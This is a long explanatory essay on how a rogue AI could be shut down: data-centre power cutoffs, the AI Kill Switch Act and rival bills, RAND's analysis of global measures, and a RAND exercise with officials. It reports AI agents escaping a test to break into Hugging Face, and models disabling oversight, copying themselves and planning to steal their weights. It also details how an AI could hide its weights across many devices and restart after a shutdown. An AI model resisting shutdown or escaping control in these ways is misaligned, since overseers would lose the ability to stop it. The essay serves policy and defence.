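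Diesel generators need so much fuel that a government can block a site's supply even if the owner won't cooperate. They burn about 0.27 litres per kilowatt-hour, so a 100-megawatt site needs 27,000 litres an hour, or 1.3 million litres for two days. That is about 37 road tankers, which police can turn back at the gate. But the site could still run for up to two days on full tanks, and the agents' whole attack on Hugging Face took 46 hours.

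Staff can stop the machines much faster by opening the breakers between the batteries and the servers, or by pressing the emergency power-off button that many computer rooms have in case of fire. Either cuts off the batteries and generators as well as the grid. Some new AI sites, such as xAI's in Memphis, also have their own gas-fired power plants. Opening the grid switches there achieves little unless someone also stops the turbines or closes the gas valve.

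Cutting the power to one building may not stop the AI, because companies run copies of a popular model at several sites and software reroutes users' requests when one site goes down. Staff therefore have to shut down every site, or first change the software that distributes the requests. A training run is easier to interrupt because it needs thousands of chips working together, but the company can resume it from checkpoints saved on disk.

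If an AI might resist, it makes sense to pull the network cables before cutting the power. Cutting the grid connection first leaves the AI running on generators for hours, still online and possibly able to tell from the power alarms that something is happening.

Governments already have some power over the grid connection. Texas's Senate Bill 6, which became law in June 2025, covers sites that draw at least 75 megawatts and connect after that year. They must have equipment that lets grid operators cut them off when electricity runs short. The state could not use this law against a rogue AI, because it allows a cutoff only during a shortage, and a site with generators would keep running. But the law requires the equipment before the site connects, when it is cheap to install. An AI law could do the same and require a breaker that also cuts off the generators.

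### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) covers AI systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop. It applies to companies that offer such a system to outsiders and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year.

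The company would have to be able to stop the model from answering requests, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts, and shut the system down. The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through CISA, could order any of these steps after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. Before giving an order, the Secretary would have to determine that one of four kinds of incident had occurred:

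- The system sabotaged or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It did something its developer or operator did not intend, and this killed at least 10 people or caused at least $100 million in damage.
- It hid a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursued a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for instance by changing its own safety restrictions without permission.

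The fourth trigger is so broad that an AI office assistant might meet it by bypassing a restriction to finish a task. An order must be proportionate to the incident, so the Secretary could not lawfully shut down a whole model over something so small, but the bill still leaves the Secretary wide discretion.

The company would carry out the order itself. According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, the government would get no switch of its own or direct access to the company's servers. The company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, that would count as a refusal. The company could also go to a federal appeals court.

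Government inspectors could visit the company's premises to check that it had obeyed, which is the closest the bill comes to physical control of the hardware. The bill does not explicitly require a company to be able to cut the power or pull the cables, and it places no duties on a landlord who only owns the building. This is a serious gap because one of the triggers is that the AI has sabotaged a shutdown. By then the software command may have failed, and the company would need a physical method that the bill had not required it to prepare. Homeland Security could partly close the gap in its detailed rules or in the voluntary shutdown standards that the bill requires it to publish.

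A company that defied an emergency order would face a fine of up to $20 million a day, or $7.3 billion a year. For the largest companies the fine alone is a weak threat, because paying it would cost less than obeying if the system earned them more than that. Homeland Security could also ask the Attorney General to take the company to court, and few boards would want to defy the government openly.

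The government has already acted against AI systems without such a law. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from the office of Rep. Ted Lieu, claims that the Department of Commerce had to "awkwardly use an export law" to shut down two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, because of their hacking abilities. This apparently refers to a government action that PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems* dates to 12 June. The Logic's *U.S. Congress members propose an AI kill switch* describes the administration's interventions more mildly, as delaying and restricting access to AI tools, and adds that the administration has played down talk abroad that it holds a kill switch. Export law controls who may receive a product, so it is an awkward tool for making a company stop running a model on its own machines.

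### Whether it would have helped in July

Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) reports concerns that the bill is a knee-jerk reaction to a single incident. The published draft is dated 13 July, the day Hugging Face locked the agents out and a week before OpenAI realised they were its own. The incident helped publicise the bill, but the sponsors must have started writing it earlier.

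The bill fits the incident badly. An incident counts only if it happens outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", and Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the breach began inside a test. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, so the government could argue that the exemption ended when the agents got out, but it does not define "other structured testing". Broadband Breakfast also notes that the breach involved a model that OpenAI had not released. That may matter less, because the bill's release condition applies to the company rather than to each model, and OpenAI also sold access to GPT-5.6 Sol.

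There are good reasons to exempt tests. Researchers provoke bad behaviour on purpose to study it, and companies would test less if every bad result could bring a shutdown order. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, who supports the bill, cites controlled tests in which models tried to disable their own oversight and copy themselves to outside servers. A better exemption would cover whatever happens inside the test environment and end when the system reaches anything outside it.

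The reporting deadline would also have been too late. A company has 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it. OpenAI linked its agents to the intrusion on 20 July, so its report would have been due on 4 August. That was 22 days after the agents lost access to Hugging Face and six days after OpenAI stopped the last version of the model. In an attack like this one, the company's own staff would have to act long before the Secretary heard of it.

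To switch off a misbehaving AI, people would also have to notice the misbehaviour. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that Anthropic tested its automated monitoring, described in its risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, against 40 simulated attacks. Over ten trials, the monitoring caught eight of the attacks every time, missed 20 every time, and caught the other 12 only in some trials. On average, it therefore caught between 23% and 47% of the attacks per trial. Anthropic designed these attacks specially, and an ordinary misbehaving agent would probably be easier to spot, though an AI that was trying to hide might not be.

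### The other bills

Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, has proposed a simpler law, the AI Emergency Button Act. It would require a kill switch in any advanced AI model sold in the United States and let the developer decide when to use it. On 16 September he asked the Senate to speed up the bill by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. According to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. Paul proposed a committee to study the risks instead, but Kennedy refused because another study could cause more delay. Representative Tom Kean Jr. introduced an AI Emergency Button Act in the House on 24 September.

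Paul's objection has some force against an open-ended requirement, but much less against the AI Kill Switch Act, whose thresholds exclude nearly all medical software. A shutdown would still affect a hospital that used a large company's model.

The Frontier Act, from Republican Jay Obernolte of California and Democrat Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The government could therefore act before any harm occurred. Because the power covers development, it also seems better suited to unreleased models.

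| Measure | Who decides on a stop | Trigger | What the stop reaches | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | one of four kinds of incident, outside testing | the company's systems, through its own controls | in a House committee on 26 November 2026 |
| AI Emergency Button Act | the developer | the developer's judgement | the developer's models, through a switch it builds | blocked in the Senate on 16 September; House bill introduced on 24 September |
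| Frontier Act | Secretary of Commerce | imminent catastrophic risk | the company's AI development | introduced in the House in July |
| Texas Senate Bill 6 | the grid's operators | electricity shortage | the grid connection, but not the generators | law since June 2025 |

A fourth proposal in Congress, the Stop Rogue AI Act, would have NIST develop ways to track AI agents, verify who built them and control them, but it contains no shutdown order. The bill addresses the first of the four tests, finding the right machine, which took OpenAI the longest in July.

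Lieu's bill has the best-placed sponsor, because House Democrats elected him chair of their caucus on 18 November. He wants Congress to pass the bill before the session ends in early January, but with only weeks left it was still in the Homeland Security Committee. His office cites a poll by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, in which 86% of voters supported a guaranteed ability to shut systems down.

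### Reluctance to press the button

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that superhuman AI would kill everyone, doubt that companies would use an off switch if they had one. In *Can we just pull the plug?*, an online supplement to the book, they write that it is hard to get companies to turn off their sources of revenue. Companies have seen AIs plan to steal their own weights, and Yudkowsky and Soares say the companies dismissed it each time, on the grounds that the AI was too incompetent to succeed or the test was too contrived to count.

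The earlier cases support these proposals only in part. Co-op, Jaguar Land Rover, UnitedHealth and Colonial Pipeline all interrupted their own business to keep an intruder from going further, but they did so because they feared for their own systems. The American telephone companies stayed connected while spies listened to their customers, though a shutdown would have hurt those customers too. A company whose AI was attacking other people would be closer to the telephone companies' position, because outsiders would suffer most of the harm while the company received most of the revenue.

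OpenAI's test earned nothing, so revenue can't explain the company's decision to let it continue on 27 June. Giving such decisions to a regulator might help if money is the problem, but a regulator could misjudge an alert just as easily as OpenAI's staff did.

Steve Newman, a software engineer who writes about AI, gives a different explanation in Second Thoughts' *Would We Really Shut Down A Misbehaving AI?*. He wrote it in late 2023, just after OpenAI's board had dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and then reinstated him under pressure. Newman argues that the people harmed by a shutdown know exactly what they are losing, while the benefit is avoiding a disaster that might never have happened, so it always seems reasonable to wait for one more piece of evidence. His example is NASA's Artemis I rocket, which managers left on its launch pad in 2022 because moving it would delay the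 launch. By the time they were sure that a hurricane was coming, it was too late to move it.

A reader replied that Newman had it backwards. The reader argued that the board did succeed in firing Altman, and that people turned against the decision only when it became clear there was no good reason for it. Switching off an AI would work too, the reader wrote, "but you better have an actual reason to do it".

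The reader is probably right that a shutdown with an obvious reason would hold, but Newman argues that the obvious reason may arrive too late. Both views fit some of the cases. Colonial's staff acted quickly, but they had a ransom note. Ukraine's Health Ministry disconnected in 2017 without waiting for certainty. Most people who have to decide whether to switch off an AI will start with something more like OpenAI's first alert, which the staff could explain away.

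Newman also pointed out that shutting down GPT-4 would be difficult in practice, because it would mean stopping several of OpenAI's services, Microsoft's separate ones, and experimental copies that nobody may have listed. The last version that OpenAI found in July 2026 was a little-used checkpoint of this sort. Microsoft had a similar lapse in 2016, when it withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and accidentally put it back online a week later.

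Newman recommends giving the decision to an independent body, much as a range safety officer decides when to destroy a failed rocket in flight. He also wants clear criteria and regular rehearsals. The AI Kill Switch Act would provide an outside authority and a list of criteria, but it does not explicitly require rehearsals, which Co-op's experience suggests may be the most useful of the three. Kennedy's bill would leave the decision with the people Newman expects to hesitate.

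Under OpenAI's new rule, staff pause an activity unless they can identify the alarm as false within 30 minutes. This deals with hesitation more directly than either bill does. The company says it eventually wants fully autonomous shutdown for severe cases. That would remove the human delay, but any false alarm that appeared severe would also stop the work.

### Misuse and disruption

Other critics worry that AI systems will be shut down too readily. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, told Reason that a government power to shut down AI was "far more likely to be used in the wrong ways" than to stop an intrusion. He also expects companies to do the minimum the law requires and stop competing on safety. The first worry has some basis, because the bill's fourth trigger is broad. The second is speculative, and a company required to maintain a way to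 shut down its models would at least have prepared for something that OpenAI struggled to do in July.

A critic quoted by Computer Weekly warns that a shutdown button at every large AI company would attract anyone who wanted to steal it, fake an order or hold it for ransom. Earlier cases support this warning. The CrowdStrike fault, and reportedly the attack on Windstream's routers, spread through a central update channel, and a central software switch has the same weakness. A hand-operated breaker is slower, but an attacker in another country cannot operate it.

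A shutdown would also hurt customers, as it did when UnitedHealth disconnected Change Healthcare. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio warns that if a model suddenly became unavailable, work that relies on it could stop overnight. Darren Guccione of Keeper Security thinks smaller companies are most exposed because they are more likely to depend on the same few models. ITPro also cites a survey by the software company Kiteworks, in which 79% of 459 security and compliance professionals had no tested way to shut down an active AI agent in real time. Kiteworks sells security products, so it gains from alarming results, but even if the true share were half that, many firms would depend on the provider to stop an agent.

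The AI Kill Switch Act directs Homeland Security to consider milder measures, such as slowing a model down, disabling one of its abilities or moving its users to a backup or an earlier version. Moving users to an earlier version is the most promising of these. Customers would lose some quality but keep working, so it would be much easier to decide to stop the newer model. This would not help if the earlier version had the same fault, or if the AI had taken over the servers that both ran on. Companies would also have to keep the old version ready and test it, which would use computing power that they would rather sell.

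### Stopping unless someone renews

All these proposals depend on someone deciding to stop the AI, but it could instead be made to stop unless someone decides to keep it running. In 2024 the Center for New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed AI chips that run only with a valid operating licence. If a government or company withheld the licence, the chip would stop working, and defenders would not have to find or reach the machine. A manager who wanted to wait for more evidence would have to sign something to keep the AI running.

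A simpler version already exists for ordinary software. In IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, Jim Sherlock of the security company ProCircular recommends giving AI agents credentials that expire after a set time. After that, an agent can no longer use the services its credentials gave it access to, though the model behind it keeps running. The July agents found new credentials whenever they needed them, so expiry would have slowed them but probably not stopped them.

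Licensed chips would be harder to get round, but the licence check is code running on the chip, and an attacker who could forge a licence would defeat it. The think tank accepts that today's versions would need hardening against determined attempts to get round them, and suggests that the countries with access to such chips coordinate so that all the most advanced ones have the mechanism. Governments could not add it to every chip already in data centres just by ordering it. A licensing system could also cut off every hospital, bank and laboratory that used the chips, by mistake or on purpose, so it would be an even more valuable target than a button at one company.

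## RAND's study of an AI spread across the world

Breakers and licensed chips can stop an AI only on the hardware that has them. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), RAND scientist Michael Vermeer considers what a government could do once copies of a rogue AI were running all over the world, on machines that nobody had listed. He thought a single building easy to cut off, but he examined three drastic measures for a worldwide spread and found none reliable.

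No AI is publicly known to have spread like this outside a test. The agents that broke into Hugging Face depended on OpenAI's systems throughout. Vermeer's figures for nuclear pulses and internet cables rest on physics and engineering, but nobody has observed how a rogue AI would react to such measures.

### A narrow question

Vermeer assumed that the AI had already spread worldwide or soon would, and that the authorities had established it was an imminent, catastrophic threat. In the worst case he considered, the AI could also control physical machinery and keep running without human maintenance. He looked only for measures with global reach that the United States could take alone and at short notice.

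These limits exclude cutting the power to a data centre or dividing up a network, which Vermeer thinks are probably critical parts of any strategy. He also briefly considered missile strikes on power stations and high-powered microwave weapons, but dropped them because they would be hard to use on a global scale. He is therefore pessimistic about three extreme measures, which is no reason to doubt that a circuit breaker can shut down a machine someone can find. He told Vox that people discussing AI catastrophes "throw out these wild options as viable possibilities", which seems to be why he tested them.

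A local shutdown has a different weakness. It stops everyone's work in the data centre, so customers will complain and may sue. Vermeer told USA Today that operators who are not liable for the damage a rogue AI does are very unlikely to use a kill switch, and that using one might not be rational for them. Congress could change that by making them liable, which would probably cost less than any of his three global measures.

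### Nuclear explosions in space

A nuclear weapon that explodes high above the ground sends out an electromagnetic pulse, which causes sudden high voltages in wires and circuits below. At the standard planning figure of 50,000 volts per metre, a conductor one centimetre long picks up 500 volts, enough to destroy small components. The aim is to destroy the electronics the AI runs on.

For the pulse to reach full strength on the ground, the weapon has to explode less than 100 kilometres up. The pulse then reaches more than a million square kilometres, but exceeds 75% of full strength only in the 100,000 or so directly underneath. The contiguous United States covers about eight million square kilometres, so Vermeer estimates that covering it would take 50 to 100 detonations. Covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. These numbers are rough because he read the area per detonation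 off a chart in a 2010 technical report. The detonations would also have to be staggered, because each one ionises the atmosphere and weakens later pulses until the atmosphere recovers, which takes an unknown amount of time.

For this to be worth doing, four things would have to be true:

- **The pulse does enough damage.** A metal-clad building without windows weakens the field tenfold, and large computing facilities may be among the better-shielded buildings. Vermeer sees no practical way to find out the real effect without setting off a weapon.
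- **There are enough weapons and missiles.** This is plausible for a list of data centres but much less so for whole continents.
- **The AI suffers more than people do.** The power grid is probably more vulnerable than the computers inside buildings. If the AI had backups or shielded robots, people might lose the electricity and telephones they needed to fight it.
- **Other nuclear powers do not retaliate.** Without warning and agreement beforehand, the launches would look exactly like a first strike.

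The second condition undermines the whole idea. If the authorities know which data centres to target, they can cut the power to those sites or to a region instead, as Vermeer points out; otherwise the pulse has to cover entire countries. His conclusion that the pulse may not be a viable option seems mild. Better data on shielding would not change that conclusion much, because the risk of nuclear war would remain.

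### Shutting down the internet

A government could shut down the internet to try to stop the AI from copying itself to new machines and its copies from working together. Vermeer considers three ways to do this, which the government could combine.

One is through routing. The internet consists of roughly 200,000 separate networks, which use the border gateway protocol to share information about which addresses they can reach. When Facebook's sites stopped announcing their addresses in 2021, the company disappeared from the internet. If the big backbone companies that connect the other networks withdrew all their announcements at once, almost the entire internet would become unreachable. But most of these companies are probably outside the United States, there is no published list of them, and monitoring systems might treat the withdrawal as a fault and reverse it. Vermeer also doubts that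 losing these companies would stop a very capable AI, because the AI might set up new routes through smaller networks.

The domain name system (DNS) looks like an easier target, but disabling it might inconvenience people far more than the AI. An AI could keep a list of numerical addresses instead of relying on names such as facebook.com, as people do. Twelve organisations run the 13 root servers at the top of the system. Nine have headquarters in the United States and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. Nearly 2,000 copies of these servers operate around the world, and other computers store the answers they have already received. Vermeer expects that most lookups would fail only about a day after the root servers were shut down.

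The third method is to disconnect cables. There are more than 1,000 exchange points, where networks connect to each other, and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Vermeer thinks physically disconnecting the whole internet in any useful time would be impossible. It would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites, and satellites and private links would still carry some traffic. But a few exchange points carry a very large share of traffic, and he thinks disabling the top 10 to 20, along with key groups of undersea cables, would probably disrupt a significant majority of it.

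A partial shutdown like this would affect copying much more than coordination. If it cut the connection between two machines from 100 megabits a second to 1, copying a one-terabyte model would take 93 days instead of 22 hours, but a 1,000-byte instruction would still arrive in under a hundredth of a second. Cutting cables could therefore do a lot against a large model that had only begun to spread, but very little against copies already in place. It would also do less against small models, since a 15-gigabyte model could still be copied in about a day and a half.

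Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, is a little more hopeful about this option than Vermeer. He points out that disrupting an AI does not require a complete shutdown, though he expects the AI would probably keep spreading. The two papers are not fully independent, because Ross Gruetzemacher, a researcher at Wichita State University, peer-reviewed Vermeer's.

None of these methods would remove the AI from the machines it was already on. People would have to do that separately, and organise the work without the internet. When Maersk's network was down, its staff could still use WhatsApp and their own phones. Hospitals, banks and traffic systems would also lose their connections, so each day offline would do enormous damage.

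### Programs that hunt the AI

Vermeer's third option is to use other software against the AI. One version, which he credits to his RAND colleague Edward Geist, is "digital vermin", simple programs that copy themselves onto as many computers as possible and use up processing power, leaving less for the rogue AI. They would behave much like malware that mines cryptocurrency on other people's machines, except that their calculations would be useless. The vermin would have to adapt faster than the AI could remove them, and Vermeer is not sure they could. He would ideally give them a kill switch for use after the crisis, but the AI might find it and use it first.

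The other version is a "hunter/killer" AI that would find the rogue AI on each system and delete it. It would need to be very good at breaking into computers and fighting an adversary that adapts, and people would have to keep control of it. Vermeer suspects these requirements conflict, because an AI restrained enough to be safe might lose to one without restraints.

The hunter would have a large advantage in computing power. A government could give the hunter whole data centres, while a rogue AI would have to scavenge from scattered machines whose owners were trying to get rid of it. Vermeer thinks this might make up for the restraints. He considers this kind of software more likely to work than the other two options, but calls it highly speculative.

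The closest precedent is the police update that removed the Emotet malware, but a capable AI would presumably be more careful about what it installed. Gruetzemacher also thinks Vermeer's programs would be more useful for clearing out an AI after it has been contained, because they can't quickly cut off what it needs to run.

Vermeer suggests using the measures in layers, starting with hunting software, then shutting down the internet to stop the AI from spreading again, and using a nuclear pulse only as a last resort. The hunting software comes first because it would travel over the same networks that a shutdown would cut. He thinks even this layered approach might fail, so he puts more weight on agreeing plans with other countries before a crisis, which would make fast local and national action possible, and on preventing the situation altogether.

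### What makes an AI hard to unplug

The earlier attacks were hard to stop because the malware spread too fast, the intruders stayed hidden, or customers could not do without the system. A rogue AI might combine these difficulties and also work against the people trying to stop it.

Dependence on AI could become a problem before any AI tries to resist shutdown. Customers who relied on a system would argue against switching it off, and so would people who thought of a chatbot as a friend.

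In 2024, METR analysed AI agents that copy themselves and obtain their own resources. According to Pulse Augur's *METR researchers warn rogue AI agents could multiply and acquire resources*, a machine-written summary, the researchers found that such agents could earn significant revenue from scams and obtain large numbers of AI chips illegitimately. They thought the authorities would probably find it impractical to shut down hidden groups of these machines. This is a judgement about police work nobody has had to do, although the long search for Emotet's servers makes it believable. METR still gave the scenario a lower priority than testing how well AI systems act on their own in general.

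Another difficulty is that the part that needs stopping may be tiny. An AI agent consists of a model plus a harness, the program that gives the model its instructions, memory and tools. Thinh Nguyen, a law professor at the University of Florida, told USA Today that a harness can be 20 to 30 lines of code and can switch to another company's model if it loses access to the first. But a harness can do nothing without a model, and the companies that sell access to models can close the accounts it uses, as long as they can recognise them. Nguyen therefore goes too far in concluding that the only way to guarantee that a kill switch works is to shut down the whole internet. His argument is stronger for models that anyone can download, since there is then no account to close.

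### The hardware an AI needs

The copies would need hardware wherever they went, which limits how well they could hide. An AI model has to fit in the memory of the chips that run it. A model with a trillion parameters, the numbers it learned in training, takes up about 1 terabyte if each is stored in one byte. Nvidia's H200, a common data-centre chip, has 141 gigabytes of memory, and servers usually hold eight of them. The model barely fits in the 1,128 gigabytes of such a server, leaving about 128 gigabytes for the text it is working on.

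A server like this draws up to about 10 kilowatts, more than a household socket can supply, and it is loud. A rogue AI would have to run each copy in a data centre or similar facility, with owners, electricity bills and staff who could unplug the server. If a million copies each needed their own server, that would take eight million chips, and somebody would notice if that many went missing.

Smaller models weaken this argument a great deal. The table shows roughly how much memory models of different sizes need, excluding working space. A good gaming graphics card is assumed to have 24 gigabytes.

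| Parameters | Bytes per parameter | Memory needed | Smallest hardware that holds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion | 2 | 2,000 GB | two eight-chip servers |
| 1 trillion | 1 | 1,000 GB | one eight-chip server |
| 1 trillion | 0.5 | 500 GB | four data-centre chips |
| 100 billion | 0.5 | 50 GB | one data-centre chip or three gaming cards |
| 30 billion | 0.5 | 15 GB | one gaming card |

Storing a model's numbers less precisely saves memory but usually makes the model somewhat worse. A model that fits on one gaming card is much less capable than the largest ones, so the copies that are easiest to hide would be the least dangerous. That may change, because developers keep finding ways to make small models better. Hardware limits are therefore a good defence against today's largest models, but nobody knows how long they will remain one.

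Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, make the same distinction in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*. They write that shutting down AI systems is "relatively technically straightforward" if the systems run only in data centres. If a system has spread widely across personal computers, they do not know whether shutting it down is feasible. For that case they suggest research into shutting down parts of the electrical grid, electromagnetic pulse weapons and aggressive cyber weapons. These measures overlap with Vermeer's list and face the same objections. The authors call the assessments in their short workshop paper preliminary, and they tested none of the measures.

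Their ratings of how ready each technique is may be more useful. They see no technological obstacle to tracking AI chips through manufacturers and distributors, or to inspecting data centres. They believe there are not yet working prototypes of chips that report their own location, or of ways to monitor or restrict consumer computers. They hope personal computers could stay exempt from controls unless advanced models had already spread or dangerous work needed very little computing power. A government that waited until then would have to monitor hundreds of millions of home computers instead of a limited number of buildings.

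A rogue AI would also need access to the chips. Barnett and colleagues suggest strict identity checks at cloud companies, banks and online job sites, which would make it harder for an AI to earn money and rent servers. It could still break in, as the July agents did when they took over a Modal customer's program. But an owner who noticed could evict it, and it would have to find somewhere else to run.

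### Coming back after a shutdown

Gruetzemacher argues that an advanced AI would need five kinds of infrastructure to operate worldwide: data centres, networks, autonomous robots, factories and electricity. He adds that some of these might be enough for it to survive in one region. By this standard, AI is far from independent, because people still run almost all factories and power stations. The list is based on reasoning about what machines require, and "advanced AI" includes systems that do not exist yet.

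He sorts the ways of stopping an AI by how much they would harm everyone else. Class 0 disrupts at most a single data centre. Class 1 restricts networks or shuts down groups of data centres. Class 2 is a widespread shutdown of electricity and production. He would reserve it for when humans are about to lose power to the AI, because it would interrupt medicine, food and water for billions of people. He expects few cases to fall between Class 0 and Class 1, because an AI that had got out of one data centre would probably be in many others, not just two or three.

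Even after containing the AI, the authorities would face much the same problem again if they reconnected everything while it was still present on some machines. Gruetzemacher gives the example of an AI that splits its weights across many people's home devices before anyone shuts it down, and leaves behind a small program that reads the news. When the news suggests that the emergency is ending, the program restarts the AI from the hidden pieces.

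An attacker that already controlled enough devices could hide the pieces fairly easily. A one-terabyte model divides into 10,000 pieces of 100 megabytes each, and few people would notice one piece on their laptop. Standard methods for protecting stored data can spread the model over 110,000 devices so that any 10,000 of them are enough to rebuild it. If defenders then cleaned nine in every ten devices, about 11,000 would be left, which is still enough. Emotet infected 1.6 million computers in less than ten months, so ordinary criminals could easily infect 110,000.

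Running the hidden model would be much harder. It would need about 50 home computers with good gaming cards, and each piece of a word would have to pass through all of them in turn. If each step over the internet took a twentieth of a second, one piece would take two and a half seconds and an answer of 1,000 pieces about 42 minutes. Gruetzemacher concedes that the delays might be excessive. An AI this slow would be a weak opponent, though it could work on several answers at once and might only need to run long enough to get back onto a proper server. During recovery, defenders would therefore gain more from guarding the data centres than from searching every laptop.

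He says the only certain method is to leave the shutdown in place or replace the networks and computers completely. He doubts any government would do this unless the damage was already close to existential. His doubt seems justified, since American telephone companies did not replace all their routers to get rid of human spies.

Gruetzemacher puts most of his hope in preparation. Stocks of food and medicine, spare power capacity and hand-operated shutdown equipment at power plants would make shutdowns less harmful, so officials would be more willing to order them. In the disconnection rule, p × L > c × d, these preparations lower c. They would also help in a war or a solar storm, even if no AI ever goes rogue.

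### RAND's exercise with officials

RAND has also tested how people might make these decisions. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), which Vermeer co-wrote, describes four runs, starting in spring 2025, of a two-hour exercise called Robot Insurgency. Participants played senior members of the US National Security Council advising the president. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts at RAND or elsewhere. Only the fourth run was made up entirely of officials.

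In the first half, a cyberattack had struck driverless cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knew who was behind it. In the second half, set a week later, the players learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack. The agents were spreading through computer systems worldwide and taking over factories, and their motives were unknown.

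In the first half, the players struggled most with deciding whom to respond to. If China had attacked, they wanted to prepare for a conflict over Taiwan. If terrorists had, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI had, they would need China's help quickly to lock down networks. They could not prepare to fight China and ask for its help at the same time. Even OpenAI needed a week to recognise its own models as the attackers in July 2026.

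The players also wanted to take the most vulnerable infrastructure offline before the attackers reached it, but they did not know which systems those were and fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors. They doubted whether the United States could carry out a wide shutdown of robots, vehicles and industrial controls. The government does not operate most of these systems, and some of the companies that make them are abroad. In the two runs where players discussed the public's role, they disagreed about whether to encourage people to destroy dangerous machines themselves. Some thought the scale of the threat might call for it, while others feared that people would smash equipment needed for the recovery.

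The players did find some steps that made sense whoever the attacker was, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised and strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure. These were also the most local steps they discussed. At the other extreme, some players raised the option of attacking the AI with electromagnetic pulse weapons.

The exercise is better evidence of what experienced people realise they don't know when they have two hours to decide than of how a real crisis would go. RAND wrote the scenario, deliberately emphasised the loss of control over AI and, in the second half, told the players who the attacker was. Most of what the players asked for, such as a list of what to shut down and someone to call at each company, is ordinary emergency planning that a government could begin without settling any question about AI. Some players added that the shutdown switches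 would have to be physically built into the machines, in case an attacker had taken over the software.
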